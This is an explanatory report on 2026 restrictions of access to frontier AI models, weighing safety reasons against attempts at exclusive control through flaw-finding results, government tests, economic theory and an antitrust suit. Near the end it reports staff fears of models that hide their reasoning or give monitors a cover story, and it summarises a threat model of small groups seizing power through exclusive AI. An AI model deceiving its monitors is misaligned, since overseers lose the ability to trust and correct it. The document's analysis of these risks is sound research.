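# Telling safety-motivated restrictions on AI access from attempts at exclusive control

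## How access to frontier AI models is restricted, and why the reason matters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. For several years, the companies that build these models sold access to almost anyone who would pay. Since April 2026 they have kept some of the strongest models for chosen customers, and the US government has begun to have a say in who gets access. Both have given safety or national security as the reason. An access restriction is any rule or decision that keeps some people, companies or countries from using a model or part of what it can do. The gatekeeper is the developer or government that makes the restriction.

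The argument over these restrictions took its present form on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. The company explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

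This could be seen as prudent. If a model can find serious flaws in every major operating system, the people who repair those systems should have it first, and Apple, Google and Microsoft employ those people. It could also be seen as giving a powerful tool to some of the richest firms in the world, three of which (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also resell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. The list alone doesn't show which reading is right, because the firms whose software most needs repair are also firms whose goodwill is very valuable to Anthropic.

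### Events from April to November 2026

Over the next eight months companies and officials in Washington imposed, loosened and rearranged restrictions several times. The main events were these:

- 7 April: Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and launched Project Glasswing, under which its chosen partners use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.
- 14 April: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was widening its vetting scheme to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams.
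- 2 June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days with the strongest models before other outside partners receive them.
- 9 June: Anthropic released a single new model under two names, which it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026): Fable 5 for everyone, with strict safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a small vetted group, with some of those safeguards lifted.
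- 12 June: The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, and the company, as it told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), cut off everyone in order to comply.
- 26 June: OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default.
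- 1 July: Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, a day after the government lifted the export controls, as it recounted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- 4 August: White House staff took invited companies through the finished federal framework, which the administration did not plan to publish, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic opened a scheme with three tiers of access, to which security teams can apply, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).
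- 30 November: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), he disclosed a delay in the company's training, a step that puts off a model for everyone, Anthropic included.

### How a restriction works and who can impose it

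The bluntest restriction is to withhold the model. This requires no action from the developer of a closed model, because the trained parameters, or weights, stay on its own servers or those of a contracted cloud company, and customers only send requests and receive answers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank, traces the practice of holding back models to at least 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages for fear of disinformation. The law leaves developers considerable freedom to decide whether to release a model. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a briefing from an international law firm, California requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model, and fines them at most $1 million per violation. The European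 Union goes further, allowing companies that have signed its code of practice, including Anthropic, to put a model on the EU market only after judging its risk acceptable. Neither regime requires a company to release a model.

Releasing a model with safeguards is a much milder restriction for most users, but it can still be severe for some. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. In Fable 5 the most important ones are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch each exchange. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so the restriction barely affects most customers. It was severe for biologists at launch, because Anthropic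 diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones.

The same classifiers also screen for distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says it worries that competitors in authoritarian countries would copy Fable 5's abilities and release them without safeguards. The filter also protects Anthropic's product from imitation, so even a narrow technical safeguard can serve both safety and commercial purposes.

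A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities, or looser safeguards, that the public does not get. In OpenAI's version, individuals who pass a largely automated identity check get existing models that refuse fewer security questions. Users who undergo further vetting can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to help with specialist work such as examining a compiled program without its source code. Anthropic instead began by choosing its partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview, and that by early June more than 200 companies and governments had it. In October, Anthropic opened a scheme closer to OpenAI's system of open applications.

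A gatekeeper can also exclude people by category, such as their country or employer. Developers do this when they decide whom to accept as customers. Governments can do it more forcefully through export controls, which restrict the transfer of a technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department used these controls in June, in an order that covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the order led to a shutdown for all users.

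Other government limits are harder to classify, because officials can request limits as well as order them. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, and the early access it provides for is voluntary. OpenAI presented its June limit as a response to a request. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which disputed its order but had to comply. In July, however, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that both companies' lists of trusted partners now needed government approval, while the White House still called participation voluntary. RUSI had already remarked, after the June directive, that a government can order a company to do what it has offered to do voluntarily. A company's announcement therefore does not always show who decided to restrict access.

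Finally, a developer can keep a model for its own use. Before the public heard of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff had used it for weeks and found thousands of unknown flaws with it. This is the only form of restriction a developer can impose without outsiders noticing, because they don't know the model exists. Most of the other forms also leave the developer's own use unrestricted. The federal framework is a partial exception. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it would limit employees' access to a model during the government's 30-day review and require detailed logs of who used it.

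All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot cut off access to those copies. Filters that run on a company's servers, like Fable 5's classifiers, are not part of the download, and a user with modest skill can train away the refusals built into the model. Anthropic could cut off every Fable 5 customer on 12 June and restore their access on 1 July, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done. A company that withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot take back published weights.

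Open-weight models also limit how long a restriction on a closed model can matter. CMS noted fears that such models could match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within six months. The White House nonetheless excluded open models from its framework, Axios reported, and added a clause that nothing in it restricts such models once their developers have released them.

### Two kinds of reason

A restriction is safety-motivated if the gatekeeper would keep it only while it reduces harm, regardless of how it affects the gatekeeper's own position. It is control-seeking if the gatekeeper wants it because it gives them or their allies a capability that others lack.

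Both definitions depend on what the gatekeeper would do if circumstances changed. Suppose software companies had repaired every flaw Mythos Preview could find, so that the model threatened nobody. A gatekeeper who cared only about preventing harm would open access, while one who wanted the advantage would look for another reason to keep the model closed. Now suppose the model was still dangerous but no longer gave an advantage, perhaps because a rival had given an equally strong model to its own partners. A gatekeeper concerned with harm would keep vetting users, but one who wanted the advantage would have much less reason to restrict access.

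Whether a restriction is safety-motivated or an attempt at exclusive control depends on the reason for it, not its effects. Anthropic could earn a great deal from a restriction that it would drop as soon as the danger passed, and a government that wants to keep a capability to itself might also keep it from criminals. A gatekeeper seeking control does not have to lie, since it can say openly that it wants an advantage. If it gives safety as its reason when safety did not motivate the decision, that reason is a pretext.

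If a gatekeeper restricts a model to prevent harm, people without access can give it a reason to relent by showing that filters have improved or that other available models can do the same things. That evidence won't persuade a gatekeeper that wants to keep the advantage for itself. The motive also matters more than it would for an ordinary product, because whoever runs a model like Mythos Preview learns of weaknesses in other people's computers before the owners do. Anthropic reported the flaws it described in April to the software's maintainers, who have fixed them. A gatekeeper with other aims could keep such flaws secret and exploit them.

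Motives for restricting access are usually mixed. The Project Glasswing announcement is mostly about defending the world's software, but in it Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". In the June executive order, President Trump paired the protection of government systems with "global AI dominance". Preventing harm and keeping a lead can call for the same restriction, as when a government fears that a hostile intelligence service will get a powerful hacking tool. But a government concerned only with harm has little reason to shut out users who pose no such threat, such as a hospital in an allied country that wants to check its own network, while a government seeking an advantage might have one.

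RUSI observed that AI companies have long included both people who talk about danger to raise investors' expectations and people who sincerely fear catastrophe. Both groups can support the same decision, which may then have no single motive.

Motives can change as well. In April Anthropic wrote that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and nine weeks later it released Fable 5. A company restricting access for safety would act that way, but so would one impatient for sales. A safety motive can also give way to a commercial one. RUSI pointed out that giving the US government early access can give a company an advantage in winning government contracts. A developer that began sharing its models early out of caution could come to value the contracts, and defend the arrangement long after the original worry had gone.

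### Three views of the restrictions

Some people see restriction as sound safety practice because they think a capability this dangerous calls for a slow and selective release, and they think the evidence about Mythos Preview supports this. CMS granted that the warnings might be partly a publicity stunt but thought it "naïve and dangerous" to dismiss them, given the findings of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body that evaluated the model.

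Others think restricting access serves the company that does it, whatever its staff sincerely believe. They point to the publicity and to the organisations lobbying for a place on the list, and they doubt that any company should have that control. OpenAI, which runs vetted tiers of its own, raised a similar doubt a week after the Glasswing announcement, when it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

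Some people think motive is the wrong question. Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, and on this view they do not need to, because a sincere gatekeeper can do as much damage as a cynical one if nobody can check or appeal its decisions. RUSI's questions about the tiered schemes lean toward this view. It asked who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse is open to those denied access.

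## The safety case for restricting access

People who defend the restrictions as sound practice start from the fact that finding a flaw in a program is the same work whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that the abilities that make such models dangerous "in the wrong hands" also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws". A developer therefore can't remove the harmful ability and sell the useful one. Filters catch some requests that look hostile, but a hospital's security team and a gang that wants to hold the hospital to ransom can make the same request to check a program for weaknesses, so the developer has to look at who is asking.

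A release is also hard to undo, even when the model is closed. The developer can cut customers off, but an attacker who had access for a week keeps every flaw the model found and every working attack it wrote. Withholding a model for too long looks easier to correct, though a firm that suffers a break-in while waiting for access can't undo the break-in.

Repairs also take time. If everyone received the model on the same day, attackers could use a new flaw within hours, while the software's maintainers were still confirming that it existed. Defenders therefore need the model first. Since nobody can list future attackers, the developer lists defenders and excludes everyone else. On this argument, a restriction has to exclude people to protect anyone.

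### The evidence of danger

By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview found nearly all of the thousands of flaws it reported in April without human steering. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model was "extremely autonomous". Anthropic described three cases:

- OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that runs many firewalls, had contained a flaw for 27 years. An attacker could crash any machine running it just by connecting.
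- FFmpeg, which a great many programs use to play and convert video, had contained one for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, the model joined several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

The maintainers of all three have released fixes, so people outside Anthropic accepted that the flaws were real. But Anthropic chose the examples, and we can't tell from them how typical these flaws were.

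It is less clear how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a draft post that Anthropic had accidentally made public in March, in which the company called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". If so, the lead was short. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4% of its hardest hacking tasks on average, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The result bears out Anthropic's forecast that the abilities would spread, and it means that holding back one company's model gained less time than the April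 announcement might have led people to expect.

The most thorough outside test came in December. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The range that succeeded it, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6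 Sol failed every time.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. In a real company, somebody might notice an intruder within fifteen hours. AISI warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its results don't reflect public use, so they aren't evidence that the version on general sale is dangerous. They do show the capabilities a user would have if OpenAI lifted the safeguards, which is the access that a trusted access programme restricts.

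The models did less well on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

None of these tests measures what attackers actually do. The NCSC has reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, which lets an AI model carry out an attack by itself, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

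This evidence partly supports the safety case because it confirms that attackers adopt AI once it is cheap and that AI makes them faster and more persistent. But the NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Attacks by criminals using cheap open models and forgotten passwords are therefore weak evidence for withholding the most capable model. A case Anthropic disclosed in 2025 is more relevant. As Nolan recalled, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's own tools against roughly 30 targets and left most of the tactical work to the AI.

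### How the defenders' head start works

The head start is the interval between the day defenders get a model and the day attackers get one as good. Within it the defenders have to complete a series of tasks:

1. The developer gives the model to people who maintain widely used software. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.
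2. The model scans their code and lists suspected flaws, with an estimate of how serious each one is.
3. Security researchers reproduce each flaw to confirm that it is real, and rate it again.
4. They report it privately to the maintainers. By convention they publish the details only after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner.
5. The maintainers write the patch. For a serious flaw found with Mythos Preview this took two weeks on average.
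6. Users install it. Until they do, the flaw still works for an attacker.

The model speeds up the scanning enormously and the other tasks much less. Project Glasswing's results made this plain.

Anthropic had promised in April to report publicly within 90 days, and did so after 45. It wrote that by 22 May, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total.

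It was more forthcoming about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain:

| Anthropic's open-source scan, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Those that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those of the 6,202 that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among the 1,752 | 1,587 |
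| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patches for the 530 | 75 |

Six independent security firms did nearly all of the checking, and nine in ten of the suspected flaws they examined were real. Patching was slow, and maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, used a broader count and found that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of the flaws, or about 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

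The security researcher Bruce Schneier objected to this record in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and thought Anthropic's refusal to release details was "a big problem". Anthropic had, in effect, already answered him in its update. Most of the 90-day periods were still running, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and publishing details of unrepaired flaws would endanger users. This is a fair defence of the secrecy but a weaker one of the patch count, because Anthropic conceded that the low number partly reflected a real problem, which was that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system.

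Slow patching lengthens the head start that defenders need, which is a reason to keep the model closed for longer. But it also means that defenders can't use much of the time they gain. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. At the rate maintainers were patching in May, they would still have been working through the backlog by then. The head start can make the most important software safer before attackers catch up, but some vulnerabilities will probably remain.

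Public models also helped with repairs. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells to anyone, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said the work went quickly mostly because these firms were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

### Disagreement among people who accept the danger

OpenAI accepts that these abilities are dangerous, but it argued in April that nobody should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that "every single team" had to be able to secure its systems and that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI instead checked identities, monitored use, and let anyone who passed apply for more access.

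Anthropic's choice makes sense if a few dozen organisations maintain the software that everyone else depends on, since one repair by Microsoft protects every Windows user who installs it. OpenAI's choice makes sense if most break-ins exploit the way an organisation has set up its own systems, which no supplier can fix from outside. Both conditions are partly true, and the NCSC's remarks about forgotten keys and unprotected connections support OpenAI's choice. Anthropic partly conceded this in June, when it wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools.

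OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices have since become more alike. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest danger level in its safety rules. By September it had decided that the model had reached that level. It planned a broad release but kept the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A month later, Anthropic opened its tiers to applicants. OpenAI had objected to picking defenders but became stricter once its own model was more dangerous, as one would expect if the danger was the reason for its decision.

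Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said many staff no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some people debating this would keep such models for internal use only, and others would stop training new ones.

Staff also feared the models themselves, describing some that hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story. Vetting customers does nothing about a model that deceives its own developer, and keeping the model inside the company doesn't remove that danger either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The argument for giving defenders a head start therefore doesn't by itself justify a policy of internal use only, which would give outside defenders nothing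 and leave the developer as the only user.

### What outsiders have measured

AISI, Irregular, Mozilla and the firms that checked the open-source flaws have all produced evidence that the models can find and exploit serious flaws, so this claim no longer depends on the developers' word. However, AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test a pre-release model with its safeguards off.

Anthropic's posts gave readers no way to check its claim that safeguards weren't yet good enough for a general release. It wrote on 22 May that no company had safeguards strong enough for models of this class, and repeated the point on 2 June, but neither post gave a measurement or defined "strong enough". A week after the second post, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The new classifiers may well have been nearly ready by then, but readers couldn't tell from the two posts how near they were.

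Nobody has directly measured whether the head start prevents attacks, which would require knowing what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. We would expect to see this if the head start had worked or if the threat had been exaggerated.

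Several findings would weaken the case. If AISI repeated its test with a security team on watch and the team regularly caught the models, the danger to well-run networks would be smaller than the December result suggests. The NCSC has already said that the attack tools now in use are noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that later ones may not be. The case would also be weaker if most of the 530 serious flaws were still open after about 20 August, by which time the 90-day periods had ended for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May. The head start would then have given defenders mostly a list of problems rather than protection. Another such finding would be that organisations that had asked for access and not received it suffered break-ins through flaws the model could have found.

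Illegal resellers may be the biggest problem for the safety case. If attackers can routinely buy access to a restricted model through someone else's account, the restriction mostly keeps out people who follow the rules.

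## The case that safety restrictions serve the restrictor

The people a restriction keeps out include the competitors of those who have access and, when a government decides who gets access, its political opponents. Sceptics think this explains much of the appeal of restrictions. They can accept that models like Mythos Preview are dangerous. They argue that companies and governments gain from choosing who may use such models, and so will restrict access more often and for longer than the danger requires.

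### How a company gains from its rivals' costs

A company can weaken a competitor by selling below cost, but this is expensive and pays only if the competitor leaves the market and stays out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method, which is to make the competitor's business more expensive to run. This can pay even if the competitor survives, because a firm with higher costs cuts its output, and the stronger firm can immediately raise its price or take customers. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

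In their model, one large firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. A rule that raises everyone's costs still profits the large firm if the price rises by more than the large firm's own cost per unit. For small changes,

price rise = c ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s))

where c is the rise in the small firms' cost of making one more unit and m is the large firm's share of the market. The other two terms measure reactions to a price rise of 1%: d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases, and s is the percentage by which the small firms increase their output.

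Suppose a safety rule adds $4 a unit to the small firms' costs and $1 a unit to the costs of a large firm that has half the market. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of the small firms' supply is 1, the price rises by $2, and the large firm earns $1 more per unit even though it must also follow the rule. If customers can easily go elsewhere and the elasticity of demand is 3, the price rises by only 57 cents, and the large firm earns 43 cents less per unit.

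A developer's spending on safety tests and classifiers depends only partly on how many customers it has, so a strict rule would probably burden the smallest developers most. Open-weight models would limit what larger developers gain from such a rule, because customers who dislike the price of a restricted model can switch to one they run themselves. A company hoping to profit from strict rules would therefore want them to cover open models too.

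Salop and Scheffman also discussed firms that persuade suppliers to refuse a competitor something it needs. Security firms and software companies now need frontier models, and a firm without access has to work with a weaker model than its competitor on the partner list.

A company seldom has to admit to such a motive, because people with better motives will argue for the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after he had reviewed proposed federal regulations. He had been surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they close legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought such alliances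 did best when they addressed a real public concern. RUSI has noted that both groups can work for the same AI company, and neither has to deceive the other.

### How a few months become a lasting lead

An invented example shows how a temporary advantage can outlast the restriction. Two firms, Alder and Birch, test the security of other companies' networks, and each has 500 customers on two-year contracts. About 125 contracts expire at each firm every six months. A developer picks Alder as a partner and gives it access to a restricted model for six months. Alder finds 40 serious flaws a week with the model, while Birch still finds 10.

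Of the 125 Birch customers whose contracts expire, 50 move to Alder, and Alder loses none of its own. Then Birch gets the model too, so the firms have equal tools again, but Alder now has 550 customers to Birch's 450. The 50 who moved have signed for two years. At $100,000 a year each, they will pay Alder $10 million over that time that Birch would have earned, and Alder can spend some of it on research.

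Alder also has more data. Over 26 weeks it found 1,040 flaws and Birch found 260. Each flaw is a worked example that a firm can use to train its own tools. If both firms now find 40 a week, Alder stays 780 ahead, although that lead matters less as both collections grow. Only Alder will have a record to show when the developer chooses partners for its next model.

The size of the lead depends on how long the restriction lasts. With one month of exclusive use and the same rate of switching, Alder would win only about eight customers. Birch can also win customers back when the new contracts expire, so one round of early access won't make Alder a monopolist, though several rounds in a row might. Alder can gain this lead without anyone having a bad motive. The developer may have picked Alder because it protects more hospitals.

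### Access as a government's reward

Governments can influence who gets frontier models even though they don't sell them. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay in the American law and policy journal Just Security, applies this idea to the executive order of 2 June 2026. It draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how some states control points in economic and information networks that everyone else has to pass through. The essay argues that the Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling such chokepoints, which allows it to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules".

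Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the framework covers. The government gets early access to those models, then helps choose the "trusted partners" who receive them next. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a date by which everyone else must have access. Just Security concluded that the government and a developer could keep a model inside a small circle for as long as both wanted.

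The order is voluntary, so this works only if developers cooperate, but Just Security expected the largest ones to want to. They have staked billions on AI and would like protection from competitors. A partnership with the White House gives them official standing, and companies confident of their influence there may do better under officials' discretion than under a law that Congress writes for everyone. Just Security also cited the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order gave no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early. A lawyer would give the same advice under a system of patronage or under any new scheme with vague rules.

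Later events fit the argument only in part. Both leading companies came to accept a government say over their partners, but the limits on access to GPT-5.6 did not last, because the administration approved a broad launch within two weeks of asking OpenAI for a limited one.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. One party would campaign with a stronger model than the other, and voters might never find out because the administration has kept its framework secret. The president could also hold back one company's model and let through a model from a competitor in which his family had invested.

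Neither has happened, as far as anyone has reported. The Center bases its suspicion on the administration's other conduct, especially its attempt to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the Defense Department. The Center conceded that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

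In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argued that advanced AI could allow a very small group to seize power, even in an established democracy. Plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work could remove that check.

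One of their routes to a coup depends on exclusive access to AI. It begins when AI systems surpass people at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading and hacking. If these systems can also do AI research, the first project to have them may improve them quickly and pull far ahead of its competitors. A few executives or senior officials then control the strongest systems and use them for their own ends. Each success adds to the group's power, and opponents with weaker AI struggle to notice or stop the plan, until the group is strong enough to stage a coup. Davidson and his colleagues therefore wanted developers to share frontier systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

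An access restriction can create the exclusive control this argument depends on, even if its designers only wanted to stop criminals. But the restrictions of 2026 fall well short of the argument's other conditions. No company has shown a large enough lead, and by June Mythos Preview had far too many users for a secret plot. The argument applies much better to a model that a developer keeps entirely to itself or shares only with a few officials.

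### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, concerns the pace of AI development. Companies that agree to slow down together can keep their places in the market without the expense of racing, and the plaintiffs object to this. Such an agreement gives no company exclusive use of better models, because it delays them for everyone.

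*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' claims in an antitrust suit. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the leading companies to coordinate limits on AI progress. The plaintiffs quote him as writing that the companies could then slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day. The plaintiffs call this an agreement among competitors to hold back output and quality, which would break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. They also allege private contacts, including a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July. They say subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have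 under competition.

The plaintiffs concede that no slowdown has yet affected the products they pay for. Much of their evidence is public, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Nobody disputes that these statements were made, but a court would still have to decide whether endorsing an essay amounts to making an agreement.

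The plaintiffs' theory doesn't require the companies to be insincere. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety's sake (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down.

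When Levine updated his account on 3 October, the court had not certified a class, so the four could not yet represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins was to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

Some American officials share the plaintiffs' suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Salop and Scheffman's analysis gives this view some support, since they found that in an industry that is hard to enter, raising every firm's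 costs equally can increase the industry's profits if customers keep buying at the higher price.

But a company that sincerely feared a race and could not stop it alone would also ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If so, a request for a broad exemption deserves more suspicion than Amodei's request for a narrow waiver.

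### Replies, and the evidence that would decide

The simplest reply is that AI companies make their money by selling access, so once a model is trained, every customer its developer turns away is lost revenue. Altman began his announcement of the GPT-5.6 limits with "Bad news" and promised to reach general availability "as fast as we can". Salop and Scheffman's strategy is attractive because it costs the dominant firm little, whereas withholding a popular model costs its developer a great deal. The reply is strong when a company restricts its own model, unless it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone. It is much weaker when a company lobbies for rules that bind others, and it doesn't apply to governments, because they lose no sales.

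Defenders of the companies also say that competitors catch up too quickly for exclusive access to be worth much. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in British government tests within about three weeks of the Glasswing announcement. A short lead can still bring a lasting advantage, as Alder's customers show, but a three-week lead would bring very little. But this argument depends on the competitor being free to sell its model. If officials approve both companies' partner lists, or the companies agree on a common pace, a second strong model need not open access for anyone.

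The last reply is that people can benefit from a rule and still support it sincerely. Yandle's theory supports this, since it requires Baptists who believe in the rule they promote. Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that scholars have used the theory to explain things as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement. A pattern this common can't by itself show that a particular rule is bad, since almost any effective safety measure will help somebody's business.

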